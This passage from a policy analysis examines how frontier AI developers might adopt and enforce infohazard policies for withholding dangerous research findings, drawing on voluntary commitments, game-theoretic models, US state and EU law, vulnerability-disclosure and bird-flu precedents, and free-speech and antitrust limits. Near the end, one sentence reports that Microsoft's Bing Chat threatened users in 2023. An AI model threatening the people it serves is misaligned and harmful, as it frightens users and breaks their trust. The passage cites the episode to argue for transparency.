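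The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers also scored what the documents contained, which may differ from what companies do. But their complaints about the wording apply directly to infohazard policies. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise like that.

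Companies can also weaken their commitments after publishing them. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made frameworks less specific, with no record of changes to explain why. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but readers need to know which commitments have been removed.

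Companies seem most likely to abandon the commitments that demand the most of them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Even so, withholding a valuable discovery is more like pausing development than publishing a document, so a company might well abandon an infohazard policy the first time it conflicted with the company's interests.

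Mistral signed at Seoul but had not published a framework by late 2025, and it came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It objected to the whole approach, telling Axios that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument because it releases its models' weights, but a shared infohazard policy among large developers would be open to the same objection.

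### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier. An infohazard commitment with similar wording would not cover a new training method until somebody had used it to build such a model.

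*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had made public. They initially agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

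A company could score zero because it had done nothing or because it hadn't published what it had done. This makes the average of 17% for protecting model weights hard to interpret, since companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. But at least one company had published enough to meet each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Companies could probably also disclose more about their infohazard reviews.

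Some points were also easy to earn. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. All 16 got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got the point for a forum that shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

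A company could satisfy a badly worded infohazard commitment just as easily, by joining a working group on responsible publication or by reporting that it had always followed its policy even though no case had come up.

Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report after, say, six months on what they had done, including what they did differently because of the promise. The White House commitments included no such mechanism, so even a high score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did.

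The newest promises seem to repeat this weakness. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, after two months of negotiation that began with an invitation from King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

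### What the Frontier Model Forum can add

The Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023 partly to share information with lawmakers, academics and the rest of the industry, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. In 2025 its member companies signed an agreement to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities in AI systems, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

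The agreement should make it somewhat easier for members to share information, as Conjecture hoped compatible policies would, though it should hardly help with training methods. But it covers what members tell one another and doesn't commit them to withhold the same findings from everyone else.

Wang and colleagues scored companies on how well they kept their promises, and the Forum's six members at the time had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The members were also large developers, and most had been among the first to sign, so membership may explain little of the difference. The Forum did publish technical reports intended partly to help companies comply, and it could also help companies follow infohazard policies by agreeing on what "private" means.

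A member company could evade the agreement by keeping quiet about a vulnerability, because the other members would have no easy way of knowing that it had one to share.

### Promising to adopt if others do

Conditional commitments address the fear of adopting alone. In the game between two laboratories, A and B, without any benefit from easier exchange, both get 2 if both adopt, and a lone adopter gets −1 while its rival gets 3. Suppose each can sign a promise that binds it to adopt only if the other signs too. If B signs, A gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, because B's promise then lapses and neither adopts. If B refuses, A gets 0 either way. Signing can therefore help either laboratory and cannot hurt it.

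With more laboratories, somebody has to choose how many must sign before the promise takes effect. Suppose there are ten laboratories, and each independently has a 90% chance of signing. Each adoption brings a benefit of 1 to every laboratory and a burden of 4 to the one that adopts.

| Signatures needed | Chance of getting them | Payoff to each signer at that number | Payoff to each laboratory outside |
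|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99% | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 93% | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 35% | 6 | Nobody is outside |

If all ten laboratories must sign, each has a strong reason to do so, because a single refusal leaves every laboratory with 0. But one stubborn director can then block the plan, much as Joliot did in 1939. Requiring only eight signatures makes success far more likely, but a laboratory that expects eight others to sign gets 8 by staying out and only 5 by joining. The 90% figure would then probably be too high.

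The number of signatures must be large enough for the signers to benefit. With three signatures in this example, each signer would get −1, so a careful laboratory would refuse to sign.

### Why rivals must be able to see compliance

All of this assumes that a laboratory that signs also complies. Suppose that in the two-laboratory game A publishes the policy but secretly ignores it. B complies because it believes A is complying, and A gets 3 instead of 2. Let *q* be the chance that B finds out, and suppose that discovery ends the arrangement and leaves both with 0. A's expected payoff from cheating is then 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 2 if *q* is below one third.

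Easier exchange of findings doesn't solve this. It raises the payoff from mutual adoption to 4, which was enough to make adoption stable when each laboratory could see what the other had done. But a laboratory that cheats in secret still gets the benefit of exchange, because its partner trusts it and keeps sharing. Laboratory A gets 5 by cheating undetected and 4 by complying, so cheating is better for it whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%.

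How likely discovery is depends on the kind of breach.

| Breach | What other laboratories see | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finding that the policy covers | The paper, although people may disagree about whether it is hazardous | Anyone |
| Telling an outsider in confidence | Usually nothing | Someone who can interview staff and read the access lists |
| Skipping reviews | Nothing, unless a hazardous paper appears | An auditor who can compare projects with review records |
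| Withholding a harmless finding as an infohazard | Nothing, or a vague log entry | A reviewer who can read the finding |

If B had a 90% chance of noticing a forbidden paper, A could expect a payoff of only 0.3 from publishing one, so it would comply. If B had only a 5% chance of noticing a private leak, A could expect 2.85 from tolerating leaks and would have little reason to prevent them. The same agreement could therefore control publication well but do little to limit private sharing.

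Rivals have little reason to complain about excessive secrecy. They suffer if an organisation spreads a dangerous training method, but they may not mind if it keeps a harmless one to itself. Excessive secrecy mostly harms outside researchers and the public, who aren't parties to the agreement. Someone would need to check on their behalf that the withheld findings were hazardous.

Auditors could make more of this visible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was opening its safety practices to evaluators permanently. The six companies that signed September's Joint Commitment have also accepted independent audits, and a board-level committee is to review reports on each company's controls. Adding infohazard reviews to an audit would cost little compared with setting up a separate inspection. Without describing any project,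 an auditor could report, for example, that a company had reviewed 40 projects and withheld five, and that two of the five looked like ordinary trade secrets.

The companies would have to let the auditor publish that last remark. They have reportedly tried to control what evaluators say, which suggests that they would resist, so the auditor's right to publish should be settled before a conditional commitment takes effect.

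A conditional commitment should also specify how a laboratory can leave. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry, since each company can relax when another does. The commitment would have the same flaw if it lapsed as soon as membership fell below the threshold. With exactly eight members and a threshold of eight, one departure would release the other seven. Requiring public notice of, say, six months would give them time to find a replacement, and would stop a laboratory from resigning on the day it wanted to publish something.

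## What could regulation require?

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law binds laboratories even when they would prefer to leave. It also binds rivals on the same day, so none has to go first. In the invented game between two laboratories, a legal duty to adopt an infohazard policy would raise both payoffs from 0 to 2, provided both complied.

A legislature could require developers to have an infohazard policy, to publish it, or to withhold particular findings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes process regulation, which limits how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do. Its food industry examples are nutrition labels for the first and bans on ingredients for the second. A duty to have or publish a policy resembles a labelling rule, while a duty to withhold a finding is closer to a ban and requires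 someone in government to decide which findings are dangerous.

### What developers must already publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice is one way for them to show compliance. Following it is optional, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies to only a small number of providers. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

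*California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* require developers to publish nearly the same information. The law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026.

| | EU code of practice | California and New York |
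|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish | Signatories with the most advanced models | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The framework itself, and a transparency report with each new model |
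| What they may remove | Details that would weaken safety or security measures, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| Whether they must explain removals | The publication measure does not require it | Yes, as far as the reason for the removal allows |
| What only officials see | The model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures, on request | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |

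The two state laws fix some of the weaknesses of the voluntary frameworks. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Their treatment of redactions also resembles Navaie's public log. A developer that removes something has to describe the kind of material, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years. Trade secrets and public safety are both acceptable reasons, and readers may at least learn which one the developer is claiming.

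### Do these rules reach research findings?

None of the three requires a developer to withhold a research finding, or to have a policy for deciding when to. California and New York define catastrophic risk as harm that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model would materially contribute to. The frameworks they require must cover the security of unreleased model weights but need not mention training methods.

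Capability insights, which would be the main concern of an infohazard policy, can take a model out of the laws' reach. If a new method cut the computation needed for training by 30%, a model that would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations would take 0.98 × 10²⁶. That is just under the threshold, so neither state would require a transparency report for the model.

The EU code comes closer to covering research findings, but it requires developers to disclose them to officials. The code's text, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to have a detailed description of a model's architecture ready for the EU's AI Office. A footnote in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes another measure, under which signatories report, at a high level, the techniques they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months. Some of those techniques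 would be secret projects under Conjecture's rules, and reporting them would add a regulator to the list of people who know about them.

The AI Act also has a research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, if they are built and used only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to the recital behind these exclusions, also at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are meant to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

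The exemption's scope matters because companies often use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use, but argues that it does unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research. On Apollo Research's similarly narrow reading of the exemption, the Act would cover a model that helps with both experiments and the company's legal work.

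Even on the broadest reading, the regulation would cover only the model, so a researcher who used a covered model to discover a cheaper training method could still publish that method immediately.

Legislators could close part of this gap with a short amendment. California and New York each list ten topics that a framework must address, and they could add an eleventh on how the developer decides whether to publish or share findings that might cause harm. Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, this would in effect require them to adopt a public infohazard policy. The EU code bars the executive who monitors risk management from also running research or product development, which is a useful rule for choosing who should make these decisions. At Conjecture, by contrast, the chief executive was also the infohazard coordinator.

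Such an amendment would not cover the small alignment groups that endorsed Conjecture's policy, because their revenue is far below $500 million. It would also give companies a reason to write vague rules, since they could be fined for breaking their own. Regulators would therefore need to set minimum requirements, such as a named decision-maker, a stated scope and a date for reconsidering each restriction.

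The state laws are also vulnerable to federal challenge. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Did a law move vulnerability disclosure?

Software security is a test case for whether legislation can revive a stalled norm. Largely without legislation, security researchers developed coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public, and enforced it with deadlines for publication. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and manufacturers, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they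 meet that deadline, it waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

Disclosure deadlines work because the finder can publish the flaw if the manufacturer does nothing. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) adds that the larger hacking conferences now expect speakers to have gone through the disclosure process before presenting a flaw.

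Many makers of cheap connected devices, such as cameras and smart plugs, published no way for anyone to report a security flaw. The UK responded with *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023*, which came into force on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers must publish a contact point and say when people who report a flaw will get an acknowledgement and updates. This information must be free, in English and available without request.

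The consultancy Copper Horse has counted manufacturers with a disclosure policy every year since 2018, in reports that the IoT Security Foundation publishes. The last column of the table shows the share that also gives timelines, as the UK law requires.

| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | With a policy and timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
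| 2022 | 27.1% | |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| 2024 (law in force from April) | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 27.7% |

The share with a policy rose by 11.6 percentage points in 2024, the biggest increase in the series, but this is weak evidence that the law had a large effect, because the 2023 figure was unusually low. The 2023 report, which the industry association ASHB (2024) reproduced, added 121 manufacturers, over 95% of which had no policy. Without them, the 2023 share was between 31% and 33%, which continues the earlier rise.

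The long-run trend barely changed either. The share grew by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024*, noted that the 2024 result matched the projection from the original sample's trend.

This comparison somewhat understates the law's effect, because the later samples contained more obscure manufacturers, which are the hardest to influence. Some manufacturers already in the sample clearly adopted policies in 2024. The number with a policy rose from 107 to 163, and only 34 manufacturers were new to the sample, so at least 22 existing ones must have changed category. One of these was Dyson, which the researchers had misclassified the year before.

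The best evidence that the law had an effect is the kind of policy that spread. From 2023 to 2024, the share of manufacturers with both a policy and timelines rose by 11.8 points, while the share with a policy but no timelines hardly moved, so the increase was in the form of policy that the UK law requires. Panesar and colleagues also found new policies that named the law or appeared among a company's legal notices.

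Comparing shops in different countries gives a mixed answer. The researchers checked how many manufacturers of popular products at each retailer had a policy:

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| EU | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US | 38% | 45% | 78% |

The UK pulled ahead of the US in the law's first year, as one would expect if the law was working. But a year later, the US had gained more since 2023 than the UK had, without an equivalent law in force. The samples are small, with only 45 American entries in 2025, and the researchers changed how many products they took from each shop. The UK law also affects the American figures, because a manufacturer that writes a policy for British customers has one for Americans too.

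Other laws could explain part of the rise, since companies may have been preparing for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act introduces reporting duties in 2026, Australia made similar rules in 2025, and the US has planned a voluntary security label. Customers can also have a strong influence. Of 48 manufacturers that sell connected devices to businesses, 44 had a disclosure policy, even though the UK law covers consumer products.

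The law therefore probably sped up adoption and made policies more specific, but the figures don't show by how much. It also did not ensure that the policies worked. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked by 2025. Life360's contact file had expired almost three years earlier.

A law requiring AI developers to publish an infohazard policy could have a similar effect, and officials could check compliance just as easily. But running infohazard reviews takes much more work than publishing a contact address. The incentives also differ, because someone who finds a flaw can force a slow manufacturer to act by publishing it, while nobody outside a laboratory can force it to keep a finding secret.

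### The bird flu papers and the limits of funding

The H5N1 influenza papers are an example of a government trying to influence publication of a particular finding. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both teams.

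In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of influenza papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals delayed the papers. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

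Redaction soon proved difficult in practice because public health laboratories wanted details of the mutations so that they could look for them in wild viruses, and nobody had a system for giving those details only to the laboratories. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by June.

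The board could only advise, and the authors and journals had voluntarily accepted a delay of several months. The episode suggests that a government that wants a finding withheld should first decide who will still receive it and how.

It also led to formal rules. Under a US policy of March 2012, agencies had to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an agency could not reduce the risks enough, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw funding. A second policy in 2014 required institutions to set up their own reviews. It also covered privately funded projects if the institution received federal money for life sciences.

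A broader policy replaced these on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to pause funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes pathogens more harmful. The deadline passed in September without a replacement, and institutions were still working under the May policy at the end of 2025.

Funding conditions are attractive because the government can impose them without a new law, and a university that depends on federal grants can hardly refuse. These conditions have little influence on a frontier AI developer, which gets most of its money from investors and customers and could give up a small grant. Even in biology, the 2025 order required officials to plan separately for research without federal funding.

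Government contracts would give officials some influence over AI companies, but a contract usually covers a product, and the company could decline it. Funding conditions would mainly affect universities, which New York's act exempts when they do academic research on AI. Statutes would therefore cover large companies and grant terms would cover academics, but neither would cover private non-profits such as Conjecture's early supporters.

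### Existing powers to impose secrecy

The US government cannot simply classify a private company's discovery, because its classification system applies only to information that it owns, produces or controls. To restrict other information, it needs a specific legal power, and the existing powers are poorly suited to capability insights.

Export controls restrict sending listed technology abroad, or sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. But they generally exempt already public information and basic research that scientists intend to publish. A laboratory could post a new training method online without a licence, yet might need one to email the same method confidentially to a partner in London if the technology were on the control list. An infohazard policy instead allows careful private sharing and tries to prevent publication.

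The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the final H5N1 paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether the requirement was lawful.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US patent office keep an application secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. The government used this power against George Davida's encryption device in 1978. An inventor who publishes despite a secrecy order can lose the patent and face prosecution. Since the act works through patent applications, an AI company can usually avoid it by keeping its training method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

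The newest power is over the release of models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

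Early access could show officials that a model can find weaknesses in encryption, for example, before anybody publishes one. It gives them no say over a paper on how the developer trained the model. But the June episode shows that the government can hold a compulsory power in reserve even when a framework is voluntary in name, and companies that consulted officials before announcing their cryptographic findings in December knew this.

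### Speech and competition law

A US law requiring researchers to withhold findings would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that prevent publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such orders.

The closest precedent for blocking publication of dangerous technical information is the case of the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*. In March 1979 a federal judge blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody creates it. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the order was constitutional. A judge who would block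 publication of a bomb design might well refuse to block a paper on a cheaper way to train neural networks, because the harm is less direct and much harder to prove.

A ruling on encryption was less favourable to the government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence to post encryption source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

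The law also limits what grant terms can require. In 1991 a federal court struck down a contract clause that required Stanford researchers to get government approval before publishing preliminary results from artificial heart research. A condition that requires a review is therefore legally safer than one that gives an official a veto.

Even a duty to publish a policy raises free-speech questions, because it compels a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. An infohazard law would be easier to defend if it required companies to report plain facts, such as who reviews papers and how many were withheld, rather than explain which ideas they consider dangerous.

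Because of these obstacles, some writers prefer to rely on social pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* summarises a 2011 paper in which Dallas Boyd proposed that the public stigmatise reckless disclosure. The summary notes that people receptive to such an appeal have probably already accepted it. Infohazard policies may have the same limitation, since the organisations most willing to restrain themselves tend to adopt them first.

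Competition law limits what rivals can agree to do without legislation. American and European law both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Two cases about car exhausts more closely resemble an agreement on research. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to limit competition in pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Those companies were delaying something that benefited the public. AI developers that agreed to withhold a dangerous method would have a much better reason, but an authority would want to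 know whether they were also protecting their lead over smaller firms.

The antitrust risk of a shared policy depends on its terms. An agreement on how to conduct reviews should be fairly safe, but one in which three leading companies share a training method and hide it from everyone else is likely to prompt an investigation. Companies can reduce the risk by reporting separately to a government body. A legislature could go further and create a narrow exemption. Alternatively, it could impose the same duty on every developer, so that rivals wouldn't need an agreement.

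### Research abroad and the loss of oversight

National secrecy laws don't stop foreign researchers from publishing. In the earlier example, ten groups each have a 10% chance a year of making a discovery. If a law barred six of them from publishing, the chance that a group still free to publish would make the discovery within a year would fall from 65% to 34%. The delay may be worthwhile, but in the meantime the country's own safety researchers would lose access to the restricted work.

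Compulsory secrecy would also make it harder to see whether companies and governments were behaving well. Casper and colleagues argued that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study risks. They gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report about it, and a secrecy law would give a company in that position a legal reason not to publish one.

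Ezell and Bucknall list reforms that would mostly increase disclosure, including weaker confidentiality protections, risk assessments by outsiders and protection for people who report risks. Under the EU code, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against staff who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Conjecture's rule of dismissing anyone who deliberately leaks a secret would need an exception for such reports.

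In California and New York, reports on safety incidents and on the risks of internal use are already exempt from public records laws. The federal government has been even less open. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the framework for access to models.

A rule requiring developers to withhold a finding could limit the damage by also requiring them to show it to an independent inspector, and by setting an expiry date for the restriction. The date would need to be hard to extend. Invention secrecy orders expire after a year unless the government renews them, but it has renewed so many that more than 5,000 have been in force at once.
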